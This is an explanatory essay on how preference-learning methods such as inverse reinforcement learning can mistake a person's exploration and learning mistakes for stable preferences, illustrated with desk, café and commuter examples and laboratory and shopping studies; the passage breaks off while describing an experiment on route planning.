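# When exploration and learning are mistaken for preference

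## How preferences are read from choices

Preference learning is the practice of inferring what a person values from what she chooses. It spares people from having to write their values down, which most would do badly, and developers have applied it to personalised news feeds, film recommendations and robots that work alongside people. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the practice and its weakness with a robot that watches a person arrange her desk. The robot assumes that she likes the arrangements she picks, so the more often she picks a layout, the more it infers she likes it. This is sensible if she has had the desk for years. But if she has just moved in and is still trying things out, she may have kept the screen by the window for most of the week only to give that layout a fair trial, or because she has not got round to the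 others. The robot would then be wrong to conclude from the number of days that she prefers it.

The robot here is an observer, meaning any system that watches a person's choices and infers values from them. It tries to estimate the reward of each option, which is the option's actual value to the person. She may not know that value yet.

### From Samuelson to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists worked out how to infer preferences from choices decades before computer scientists took up the problem. The consumer theory of the 1870s explained purchases by utility, meaning feelings of pleasure and pain that no one could observe. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, describes how economists in the 1930s and 1940s reduced utility to a ranking of options as better or worse, hoping to give the theory a firmer empirical basis. In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Paul Samuelson complained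 that even the most modern analysis still showed traces of the utility concept. He proposed to "start anew … dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006) and to define preference by choice, without mentioning mental states. Economists have largely declined to go that far, but they still infer preferences from choices.

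If a consumer chose one bundle of goods when another was available, for instance because the other cost less, she revealed a preference for the bundle she chose. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace how economists built tests of consistency on this definition. A consumer fails Samuelson's own test, the weak axiom, if she reveals the opposite preference on another occasion. In 1950 Houthakker extended the test to longer cycles, such as revealing a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1967 Afriat gave the exact conditions under which some utility function fits a finite record of purchases.

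In the desk example, she puts the screen by the window on Monday when she could have put it by the wall, and does the reverse on Thursday. Under the weak axiom, these choices contradict each other. Afriat's condition, which is slightly looser than Houthakker's, allows both choices if the layouts cost the same, but only by treating her as indifferent between them. Both conclusions are wrong, because she was only comparing the layouts.

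Computer scientists infer preferences from choices using inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They studied it in Markov decision processes, where each action brings some reward and moves the person into a new situation in which she must choose again. In their survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) define inverse reinforcement learning as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, which avoids having to specify the reward by hand. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explicitly connects the method to revealed preference. The main difference is that work on eliciting preferences usually deals with single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning handles long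 sequences of them.

Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. They used heuristics to choose among the candidates, such as preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives. Degeneracy arises even when the person behaves perfectly, and it leaves too many reward functions that fit. Mistaking exploration for preference is a different problem, because it treats an exploratory choice as evidence against the correct reward function.

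### Two models of the chooser

The first work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people always act optimally. Real people do not, so researchers added random slips to the model. The model now describes a noisily optimal person, who knows her own rewards, picks the best option most often, and makes slips that do not depend on the past. There are two common ways to express this model mathematically.

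In the epsilon-optimal model she takes the best option with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random. With N options, and a random pick that may land on any of them, this gives

P(best option) = 1 − ε + ε/N
P(any other option) = ε/N

With four options and ε = 0.1, values that Chan and colleagues use in their simulations, she picks the best option 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. She is therefore as likely to pick a terrible option as one that is nearly the best.

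The Boltzmann model makes costly slips rarer than cheap ones. The probability of choosing option a rises exponentially with its reward R(a):

P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·R(b))

where the sum runs over all the available options b. The number β measures how good an optimiser she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she never errs. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, relate how several research groups with different motives converged on this formula, and how others then carried it over from demonstrations to comparisons, where the person says which of two courses of action she prefers. Later work, which they credit to Jeon, Milli and Dragan, showed that corrections, rankings and even pressing a stop button can all pass for Boltzmann choices. So whatever the formula gets wrong about people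 may travel quite far.

Given either model, Bayes' rule turns a choice into a belief about reward in one line:

P(R | a) ∝ P(a | R) · P(R)

After seeing choice a, the observer's belief in a possible reward function R is proportional to its earlier belief in R multiplied by the probability that someone with those rewards would have chosen a.

A few days of choices can make the observer confident. Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities, equally likely at the start: the window layout is worth 1 to her and the wall layout 0, or the reverse. With β = 1, one day by the window raises the probability of the first possibility from 50% to 73%. Three days in a row raise it to 95%, and five days to more than 99%. (The epsilon-optimal model with ε = 0.1 reaches 95% after one day.) These figures are correct if each day is a separate, informed choice between the two layouts. If she decided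 on Monday to test the window layout for a week, she made one decision rather than five, and she made it before she had experienced either layout.

### What the models take for granted

Both formulas put the true reward R in the place where the person's reasons belong, and at least three assumptions go in with it.

Chan and colleagues write that a key assumption in reading preferences from choices is that the person knows what her options are worth, at least well enough to select the best.

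Another assumption is that her rule of choice is stationary, meaning that it does not change over the period of observation. Neither formula has a term for time or for earlier choices. According to AIhub, inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes a stationary rule. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the studies that model human error more carefully have held the person's rule fixed over time.

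The remaining assumption is that she chooses an option for its own reward. This needs qualifying in sequential problems, where the value of an action includes the rewards that follow from it. The observer therefore allows that she may do something tedious today to be in a better situation tomorrow. But the usual models count only the changes an action makes to the world and leave out how it changes what she knows.

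Economists rely on similar assumptions. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, notes that formal statements of their theory typically list two axioms about preferences, that people can compare any two options and that their rankings contain no cycles. He argues that using the theory requires further assumptions, including that preferences stay largely unchanged during the period of interest and that they determine what people choose. He regards these as often harmless idealisations. Someone buying a car may well know the models on her shortlist and hold a steady ranking of them while she decides. This defence is fair, though it works best for people near the end of their search.

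A modified Boltzmann formula shows where the trouble enters. Write the probability of choosing option a on day t as

Pₜ(a) ∝ exp(β·[Eₜ(a) + Lₜ(a) + Cₜ(a)])

Here Eₜ(a) is her current estimate of the option's reward, Lₜ(a) is the value for later choices of what she will learn from this one, and Cₜ(a) is the value she places on finding something out for its own sake. The standard model is the special case in which her estimate equals the true reward from the start and the other two terms are zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a learner with only the estimate term, and assume that her estimate converges to the true reward over time. The terms for learning and curiosity are only a sketch, since people may explore in ways other than adding a bonus to their estimates.

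A person makes a learning mistake when she chooses a worse option because her estimate of the rewards, or her belief about how the world works, is wrong. A wrong estimate breaks the assumption that she knows her rewards, and a false belief about the world breaks the wider assumption that she knows what her choices will bring. Stationarity fails too, since her estimates and beliefs change with experience. She may still be choosing each option purely for its own reward, as best she can judge it. Hausman gives the example of a person who passes over the thing she prefers because she wrongly believes it is unavailable, and concludes that no one can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs.

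Exploration means choosing an option at least partly to learn from it. This breaks the assumption that the chooser picks an option for its own reward, since she may pick a layout she expects to be worse. She explores only if she doesn't fully know her rewards, because otherwise she would have nothing to learn. She normally explores less as she learns more, so her rule of choice again changes.

Curiosity-driven choice also violates the own-reward assumption, but it can satisfy the others. Someone who knows exactly which desk suits her may spend an evening reading about treadmill desks with no intention of using one, and she may do this sort of reading every week at a steady rate. An observer using the standard model will infer that she likes treadmill desks.

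The noise in the models can't fully account for exploration and learning. An observer could raise ε or lower β and treat every trial as a slip, which would help somewhat by making the observer more cautious. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration. It describes an inability to pick the best option reliably, and β would have to grow over time to imitate a person who explores first and settles later. Random slips are independent of each other, so they tend to average out over many observations. A learner's errors, however, depend on her past experience, and Chan and colleagues describe them as self-reinforcing.

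### The bandit problem and regret

The standard setting for studying someone who does not yet know her rewards is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". She faces several options, called arms, each of which pays a random reward with a fixed average that she does not know. In every round she chooses one arm and sees only what that arm pays. A strategy is a rule that uses all her past choices and payoffs to determine her next choice, or the probability of each possible choice. The simulations of Chan and colleagues have four arms and fifty rounds, and an arm pays either one or nothing.

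Regret measures how well she does: it is the total reward she loses, on average, by comparison with always choosing the best arm. If M is the highest average, mₖ the average of arm k, and nₖ the number of times she has chosen it, then

regret = Σₖ nₖ·(M − mₖ)

Suppose three desk layouts have average rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Over twenty days, she uses the best for twelve days, the middle one for five and the worst for three. Her regret is 5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a learner "no-regret" if her regret per round shrinks towards zero in the long run. The name is slightly misleading because her total regret may keep growing.

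Some regret is unavoidable. Chan and colleagues restate the classical result that, for any strategy, there are bandit problems on which expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. So even a person who learns as well as possible will sometimes choose worse options, and the observer cannot dismiss those choices as careless.

Chan and colleagues call the observer's task the inverse bandit problem. The observer must recover the rewards from the sequence of arms a person chooses, without seeing what reward she gets from any of them. She learns from those rewards, but the observer sees only how that learning affects her choices. Chan and colleagues remark that "inverse reinforcement learning" is something of a misnomer. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial, but inverse reinforcement learning assumes a person who has nothing left to learn.

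### Discovering a preference and changing one

In the bandit problem, each arm's average payoff is fixed. The player's opinion of the arms changes, sometimes completely, but their value to her stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film viewer who samples a range of genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. In their model, her true reward function was the same throughout, and she discovered it. This section is about that kind of discovery, not about changes in taste, such as when someone who enjoyed comedies no longer does after some years.

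A change in taste and the discovery of a taste can look the same from outside, since both viewers watch comedies first and thrillers later, but the observer should treat them differently. If the viewer's taste has changed, her early choices were good evidence of what she liked then, and the observer should give them less weight as they age. If she was discovering her taste, her early choices are evidence of the same taste as the late ones, but the observer has to read them as the choices of someone who did not yet know what she liked. Regret, at least in the form above, also assumes that the viewer is discovering a fixed taste, because it compares every round with one fixed best option.

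The line between the two is less firm than the mathematics suggests. Hausman takes a preference to be a person's own overall ranking of the options. In that sense, someone who comes to rank thrillers first has changed her preference, and whatever stayed fixed needs another name, which is a good reason to call it reward. There also has to have been a fixed reward to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates gaps in a person's preferences that can close in only one way, typically through further knowledge or reflection, from gaps that could close in several ways, where the outcome is undetermined. Chan and colleagues mention better posture as one benefit of a desk layout, and whether a layout is good for someone's posture is plausibly a fact about her body that was true before she tried it. We can be less sure of that for a taste in films, because watching them may partly form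 the taste.

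## Trial choices made to gain information

Even when a person's reward is fixed, she usually has to discover it by choosing, and she will sometimes choose things she expects to enjoy less. Suppose her regular café satisfies her on 60% of visits, and a new café opens next door. She knows nothing about the new one, so she treats every satisfaction rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives an expected rate of 50%. If she has time for only one more coffee before moving away, she should go to the regular café. If she has several visits left, the new café becomes more attractive, because she can keep going there if she likes it and stop if she doesn't.

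### The café example

Say she has five visits left. If she spends them all at the regular café, she can expect 5 × 0.6 = 3.00 good ones.

Her alternative is to try the new café once and then spend the other four visits wherever looks better. The first visit is good with probability 0.5. To revise her estimate afterwards she can use a simple consequence of Bayes' rule: for someone who starts with all rates equally likely, the expected rate after s good visits out of n is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One good visit raises her estimate for the new café to 2/3, and she stays. One bad visit lowers it to 1/3, and she goes back to the regular café with its 0.6. Over the five visits she can expect

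0.5 + 4 × (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5 + 4 × 0.633 = 3.03

good ones. The trial costs her 0.1 of a good visit on the first day and earns back 0.033 on each later day, so she breaks even after three later visits and profits from the fourth. The gain is tiny here, but with twenty visits ahead it would be about half a good visit. The figure of 3.03 also slightly undersells the trial, since she may leave the new café after a later disappointment too. If she makes the best use of that freedom, she can expect 3.09.

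Now add a preference learner that observes where she goes but not whether she enjoys it. It starts with the same information as she does, so it gives the new café a 40% chance of being the better one (a rate above 0.6). It uses the epsilon-optimal model with 10% random choices, so it expects her to visit the better café with probability 0.95 and the worse one with probability 0.05. She goes to the new café, and Bayes' rule gives

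(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.38 / 0.41 = 93%

The right answer is still 40%. She went because she knew nothing about the new café and had five visits left, and she would have gone even if its true rate had been 0.1.

Her next choice does carry information, because under her plan she returns to the new café only if the first visit was good. After a second visit there, the observer that assumes noisy optimality computes

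(0.4 × 0.95²) / (0.4 × 0.95² + 0.6 × 0.05²) = 0.361 / 0.3625 = 99.6%

An observer that knew her plan would deduce only that she had one good visit. That makes each possible rate more likely in proportion to the rate, so the probability that the rate exceeds 0.6 becomes 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If she goes back to the regular café instead, the mistaken observer counts one visit to each café. The two visits cancel, and its probability returns to 40%. The observer that knows her plan deduces that the first visit was bad, which gives a probability of 0.4² = 16%.

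| Visits observed | Belief that the new café is better, assuming noisy optimality | The same belief, knowing her plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| New café | 93% | 40% |
| New café twice | 99.6% | 64% |
| New café, then regular café | 40% | 16% |

When she decides to return to the new café, she has had one good coffee there and should be only 64% confident that it is better. The mistaken observer is much more confident. It also overestimates the chance that the new café is better whether the first visit is good or bad. Good and bad first visits are equally likely, so the correct observer's belief after her second choice averages (64% + 16%)/2 = 40%, which is where it started. The mistaken observer's belief averages 70%. Across thousands of people trying thousands of new cafés, it would systematically overrate the new ones.

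Assuming more noise doesn't fix this. If the observer assumed that half of her choices were random, the three beliefs would be 67%, 86% and 40%. The last stays at 40% at any noise level, because one visit to each café always cancels out. Her visits should be weighted differently, and the first should get no weight. Her next choice depends on whether the new café satisfied her, which happens 80% of the time on average if it is better than the regular one and 30% of the time if it is worse. Returning to the new café is therefore evidence of 80 to 30 in its favour, or about 2.7 to 1, and going back to the regular one is evidence of 70 to 20 against it, or 3.5 to 1. The noisily optimal model with 10% random choices gives every visit a weight of 19 to 1, including the remaining three, which reveal nothing more under her plan, so its estimates become increasingly overconfident.

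### Bonuses for the unfamiliar

The café was easy to plan for because it involved one unknown option and five visits. Wang and Wilson (2026) point out in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* that in most cases nobody can compute the choices that maximise long-run reward. Theorists have instead proposed simpler rules. Some use directed exploration, in which the person deliberately favours options she knows little about, while others use random exploration, in which she sometimes chooses by chance an option she would otherwise neglect.

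The best-known directed rules use an upper confidence bound, which is an optimistic but still plausible value for an option's reward. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, write out one version. In every round the person

1. takes the average reward she has had from each option so far;
2. adds a bonus of √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times she has chosen that option;
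3. chooses the option with the highest total;
4. updates its average and its bonus.

The bonus for an untried option is infinite, so she tries everything at least once. Suppose she plans twenty café visits in all and has had six good visits out of eight at one café and one out of two at another. The familiar café scores 0.75 + 0.87 = 1.62 and the less familiar one 0.50 + 1.73 = 2.23, so she goes to the less familiar one, though its record is worse. If that visit is bad, its score drops to 1.75, still higher than 1.62, and she goes again. If the second visit is also bad, the score drops to 1.47 and she returns to the familiar café. An observer counting visits would have recorded two in a row to the less familiar café, even though both were bad.

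An option's bonus shrinks each time she chooses it, so exploration tapers off smoothly under this rule. Guo and colleagues contrast this with successive elimination, in which she rotates through all the remaining options and drops one when its average falls clearly behind. Exploration ends abruptly under that rule, and while the rotation lasts, she chooses the best and worst remaining options equally often.

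People who respond to suggestions can use the same confidence bounds more permissively. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models someone who receives one recommendation at a time. She accepts it unless another option is clearly better, meaning that a pessimistic estimate of the other option is at least as high as an optimistic estimate of this one. The woman in the café example has made so few visits that she would accept a recommendation for either café. Her acceptance would be very weak evidence that she likes the café, since it would show only that she can't yet rule it out.

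In the 1970s, John Gittins developed another rule, which gives learning an exact value. To find the new café's Gittins index, she compares that café with an imaginary one that guarantees a fixed rate of satisfaction. She can either go to the guaranteed café from now on, or start at the new one and switch to the guaranteed one whenever she likes. The index is the guaranteed rate at which she would be indifferent between these two plans. She works out each option's index separately, chooses the option with the highest, observes the result, and recalculates that option's index.

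The regular café has an index of 0.6, because she has nothing to learn about it. For the new café, the same calculation over five visits gives about 0.64, although its expected rate is 0.5. Gittins defined his index for an endless series of choices, with later rewards discounted at a constant rate. If each visit counts 10% less than the one before, the new café's index is about 0.70. Under such discounting, always choosing the option with the highest index is the best possible strategy, provided that options don't change while she leaves them alone. Chan and colleagues therefore use it as their benchmark for near-optimal play. If someone who follows this rule goes to the new café, her choice shows that its index is above 0.6. The observer mistakes that index, which includes the value of learning, for a reward.

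### Exploring by chance

In the simplest kind of random exploration, a person adds noise to her estimate of each option's value and chooses the option with the highest result. More noise means more exploration, and she can reduce the noise as she learns.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, adjusts the noise automatically. She holds a belief about the reward of each option in the form of a range of possible values, some more likely than others. In each round she

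1. draws one value at random from her belief about each option;
2. chooses the option with the highest draw;
3. observes the reward and revises her belief about that option.

At the cafés, the draw for the regular one is always 0.6, and the draw for the new one is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The new café's draw is higher with probability 40%, so that is how likely she is to try it. After one good visit she would return with probability 64%, and after one bad visit with probability 16%. These probabilities match the correct observer's beliefs in the table because Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that the person assigns to it being the best.

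Unlike the plan above, the rule ignores how many visits she has left, so she would try the new café 40% of the time even on her last day in town, when she could no longer use what she learned. The rule also doesn't give novelty any value in itself; it leaves her undecided while she has little evidence. To an observer, her choices look much like those of a noisily optimal person who makes random mistakes, except that her apparent mistakes become rarer as she grows more certain.

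### What people do in the laboratory

Ordinary choices make it hard to tell whether people follow anything like these rules. People mostly choose what has paid well, so the options they know least about tend to be those that have paid badly, and a preference for reward can mask a preference for information. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, separated the two with an experiment called the Horizon Task. Each participant played 320 short games on a pair of slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points, one of which was always better on average. For the first four plays, participants had to use the machine indicated on the screen. In some games they saw two payoffs from each machine, and in others they saw one payoff from one machine and three from the other. They then chose freely, either once or six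 times, and knew in advance which it would be.

The researchers analysed only the first free choice, when participants in long and short games had the same kind of evidence about the machines and differed only in how much they could still use new information. In the long games, participants chose the less familiar machine more often, picking it half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower than the other's. A preference learner that fitted the standard model to those choices would rate the two machines as equal.

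Wilson and colleagues then fitted a formula in which each machine's appeal was its average payoff plus a bonus for being informative, with some noise added. The bonus was larger in long games for 25 of the 30 participants they analysed, and the noise was larger for 28. So people explored in both ways, and did so more when exploring was more useful. But their information bonus was larger than optimal, and an optimal player would have had no noise. The participants were Princeton students playing for points, so the study provides little evidence of how far people will explore when a bad choice loses them money or a meal. It is still strong evidence that people give up some expected reward for information, because the design rules out the obvious alternative that they just liked the less familiar machine's payoffs.

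Wang and Wilson reproduced both effects with 65 participants and tested how much of the apparent randomness in their choices was due to chance. Without telling the participants, they presented every game twice, several minutes apart, with the same dictated plays and the same payoffs. If some overlooked feature of the display makes a person pick the machine with the lower average, she should make the same choice both times, but if she picks it by chance, her two choices should be independent. Someone who picks the lower machine by chance 20% of the time would choose differently in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the pairs.

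Participants contradicted themselves less often than pure chance predicts, but still fairly often. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability was a fixed response to what was on the screen and at most 86% was random. Even the 86% may have causes unrelated to the screen. They give the example of a diner who avoids her usual restaurant because she has seen an ex-partner go in. A scientist who didn't know about the ex would treat her decision as noise. The noise term in a preference learner likewise absorbs every reason that the designers left out of the model.

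People approach uncertainty up to a point and avoid it when it is very high, according to *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*. Participants chose which of two options (called tables) to explore, and the difference in uncertainty between the tables predicted their choices better than the other quantities tested. Simulated explorers driven by uncertainty alone kept returning to the tables that were harder to learn about. The number of their visits to a table partly measured how difficult it was, which is a problem for anyone who infers liking from repetition.

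Neuroscientists who combined models of reward learning with brain scans and pupil measurements concluded that most choices of an apparently inferior option come from imprecise learning. On this account, a participant tries to pick the best option but updates her estimates inaccurately after each payoff, so she sometimes ranks the options wrongly. The size of these errors varied from trial to trial with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, and with brief widening of the pupils. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* reports an experiment that separated imprecise learning from variable choice. In one condition, participants chose more variably but learned more precisely.

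Imprecise learning is a serious alternative explanation for choices attributed to random exploration. It explains directed exploration less well, because there is no particular reason for inaccurate estimates to favour the less familiar machine, let alone to favour it more in longer games. It also fits the Horizon Task less well than many other experiments, because earlier payoffs stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them. People do seem to explore for information, but researchers have probably also counted many errors as exploration.

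### What people do when they shop

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from food delivery orders. In *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers of a large online delivery service. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* appears to use the same data, apart from one extra order. Its data come from Deliveroo and cover 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities during February and March 2018. Customers placed about eight orders each, while cities had an average of 155 restaurants. Some customers will have ordered before February, but few can have known how much they would like most of their options, as a noisily optimal customer would.

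Schulz and colleagues fitted computational models to the orders and found that customers directed their exploration towards restaurants they were uncertain about. Customers also adjusted how much they explored according to the average quality of restaurants in their city. They generalised from features that restaurants share, which led them to promising places they hadn't tried.

This last finding qualifies the café example. A customer who orders from an unfamiliar restaurant has usually seen its cuisine, price and rating, so her first order does carry some information about what she likes. But it reveals what she expected, so an observer should give it less weight than an order she places after tasting the food. The evidence is also less direct than in the laboratory, because nobody controlled what customers knew before they ordered, and people try new restaurants for other reasons, such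 as a guest picking the place. Two of the authors worked at Deliveroo, which explains their access to such a large dataset and is not in itself a reason to doubt the result.

Supermarket purchases fit the theory less well. Research Live's *When people are willing to try new products* describes a study of the Tesco loyalty-card database. Brad Love of University College London, who also co-wrote the food-delivery analysis, led the team, which worked with the customer-data company dunnhumby. They examined more than 280,000 anonymous shoppers over several years in six categories: beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, washing detergent and yogurt. Shoppers needed at least 50 purchases in a category to be included, and each category supplied between 39,105 and 79,988 individual records.

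One study of shoppers found that the longer someone's run of purchases of one product, the less likely she was to try another. Shoppers were also more receptive to coupons for alternatives when they had only recently begun a run. Laboratory tasks where payoffs drift over time show the opposite pattern, with people exploring more as they become less certain how the options compare. That pattern would predict more exploration from a shopper who has bought the same coffee for a year, since she may have lost track of the alternatives.

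The team's explanation is that preferences can follow choices. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* develops this idea into a model in which each choice shifts a person's preferences towards the option she chose and away from those she rejected, keeping her preferences consistent with her past choices. In a simple simulation, these shifts were enough to produce strong preferences without any outside feedback about which option was better.

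The supermarket pattern doesn't require that explanation. A shopper with a fixed taste who tries a few coffees and settles on the best will also explore less over time, as she would under both the café plan and the upper-confidence rule when rewards don't change. She will also have longer runs with the products she likes most, so a long run will seem to make her less likely to switch even if buying a product doesn't change her taste for it. The data do count against the idea that shoppers keep checking the alternatives as their knowledge of them becomes outdated.

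Suppose a shopper buys her first packet of a coffee to find out what it is like, and the observer infers that she prefers it. The observer is wrong at first. But if preferences follow choices, buying the coffee may make her like it more, and she may buy it again partly because she bought it before. The observer's estimate may then become true, even though it was never justified.

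## Mistakes made while learning

A person can mislead an observer without exploring at all. Suppose the woman with the two cafés never makes a visit in order to learn, and always goes where her average so far is better. She knows that her regular café satisfies her on 60% of visits, but not that the new café would satisfy her on 80%. One morning the queue at the regular café is too long, so she tries the new one and gets a bad coffee. Her average for the new café is now zero, and she never goes back. Over a hundred visits, the observer sees 99 to the regular café and one to the new one, and ranks them the wrong way round.

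### Slips and learning mistakes

If she knew both cafés well and went to the wrong one only by random slips, 5% of the time, she would make about 95 of her hundred visits to the new café, and further visits would make the observer's ranking more reliable. Her learning mistake, which began with one bad coffee, can persist because she no longer makes the visits that would correct her estimate.

Longer observation therefore makes the observer more confident in the wrong ranking. An observer that assumes she chooses at random 10% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of a café by 19 each time she visits it. After 98 more visits to one café than to the other, it puts the odds on the wrong ranking at about 10¹²⁵ to 1. An observer that knew her rule would count only the bad coffee as evidence. It would also favor the wrong café, but it would give the new café a 16% chance of being better, so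 modest evidence could reverse its conclusion.

Even if her first coffee had been good, a bad second one would have lowered her average for the new café to 50%, and she would have left. That possibility adds another 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% to the risk. Including all the later ways her average can fall below 60%, the chance that she permanently abandons the better café is about 43%.

She can make this mistake even when she chooses sensibly. If she has only five visits left, returning to the regular café after one bad coffee is the right decision given what she knows. With a hundred visits left, a good explorer would try the new café again. So although exploration misleads the observer at first, it also makes this more lasting error less likely.

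Computer scientists call her rule greedy, and for decades they believed from simple examples like this one that it fails in general. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) gave what they believe are the first general proofs. In the simplest failure, every early trial of the better option goes badly. The chance of that falls quickly as the number of early trials grows, but they proved that the overall chance of failure is much higher. If she had to visit the new café five times before judging it, the chance of five bad coffees would be 0.03%, but she would still have about an 18% chance of eventually abandoning it.

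In their model, customers each buy once and can see how every earlier purchase turned out, and a whole population can settle on the worse product. If a thousand people with the same tastes learned separately instead, about 570 would end up at the new café and 430 at the regular one. An observer that pooled their choices would rank the cafés correctly but would conclude that tastes were fairly evenly divided, even though all thousand would be happier at the new café.

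Some greedy learners recover from their mistakes. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the exact conditions under which greedy choice succeeds or fails in the long run. It succeeds, for example, when there are two options whose average rewards add up to a known total, because choosing one also provides information about the other. Mistakes last when a person learns nothing about the option she rejected from the one she keeps choosing.

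### Commuters during the London Tube strike

Such mistakes are hard to observe outside a laboratory because something has to make people try the alternative. A strike on the London Underground did this on 5 and 6 February 2014, when 171 of the 270 stations closed for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records from 19 January to 15 February to follow commuters who took the Tube in the morning peak on all 18 normal working days. Before the strike, a preference learner would have treated their daily routes as strong evidence of what they liked.

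Some commuters who had to find a new route didn't return to their old one when the stations reopened. The Spectator's *The Wiki Man* gives the share as 5%. In the version of their paper published in 2017, Larcom and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of commuters had not been taking their best route. The change was larger where the schematic Tube map distorts distances more, as one would expect if people had been choosing routes based on poor information.

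Larcom and colleagues themselves read choices as preferences when they infer that a new route is better because commuters stayed on it. But this inference is safer than most, because these commuters had tried both routes. The records end six working days after the strike, so "lasting" means at least a week or so. The 5% may also understate the number of mistakes. The first strike day was wet and many lines ran fewer trains, so some commuters may have tried a better route on an unusually bad day and given it up, as the woman gave up the new café.

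### False beliefs about how the world works

The woman was wrong about how good the coffee was, but people can also know what they want and be wrong about how to get it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. They may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed, and settled for the café. An observer that assumes they already knew the shop was closed will instead infer that they like the café best and are a little erratic in their choice of route.

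Evans and colleagues built a model that estimates a person's beliefs and preferences together. In the model, if she was confident the noodle shop was open, her route is most plausible when she also likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her route gives no information about whether she likes them. The researchers also asked 40 people to explain this route in their own words and 31 to explain another one. For each route, the participants and the model agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, and false beliefs ranked highly.

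These experiments show that people readily explain choices by false beliefs. They can't show that these explanations are correct, because the walker was invented and had no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues accept this limit and list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, set out the mathematics for people who steer something. The value of action a in situation s is

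Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a)·[R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the situations s′ that might follow, T is the probability of each, R is the immediate reward, V is the value of being in the new situation, and γ discounts the future. The person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using Q in place of the reward. A standard observer uses the true probabilities for T. Reddy and colleagues use the probabilities that the person believes in, so that an action can be close to the best by her own lights and bad in reality.

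They tested this on a simulated person navigating a grid with false beliefs about where her moves would take her. The standard method failed to learn her rewards. They also estimated her beliefs from tasks whose rewards they already knew. When given those beliefs, the same method learned her rewards accurately.

They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. An observer who assumed they meant to crash might have concluded that they had some liking for hard landings. The researchers looked for the version of the game's physics under which the players' actions made the most sense, and found that it ran more slowly than the real game. They then had a computer replace each action with one that would have the effect the player apparently expected. With this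 help, players landed successfully more often, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the fitted physics captured something about the players, though perhaps not a belief. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute. They also assume that each player's beliefs stay fixed. That assumption suits a beginner less well than someone who has practised and still finds the controls baffling.

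### An experiment on belief and feedback

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, changed people's beliefs at random while keeping their goal the same. Their 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University, planned routes for a character called Elfie the Elf, who had to cross a grid of 6 by 12 squares to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Each participant

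1. saw pictures of the ground, was assigned at random to a version with dry grass or one with ice, rated how likely Elfie was to slip beside a hole, and drew some routes as a baseline;
2. received one of two messages at random, either that the ground was stable and the edges were safe, or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes;
3. rated the risk of slipping again;
4. gave feedback in three games, by choosing between two routes, by dragging points on a proposed route to correct it, and by placing obstacles that made Elfie stop and plan again.

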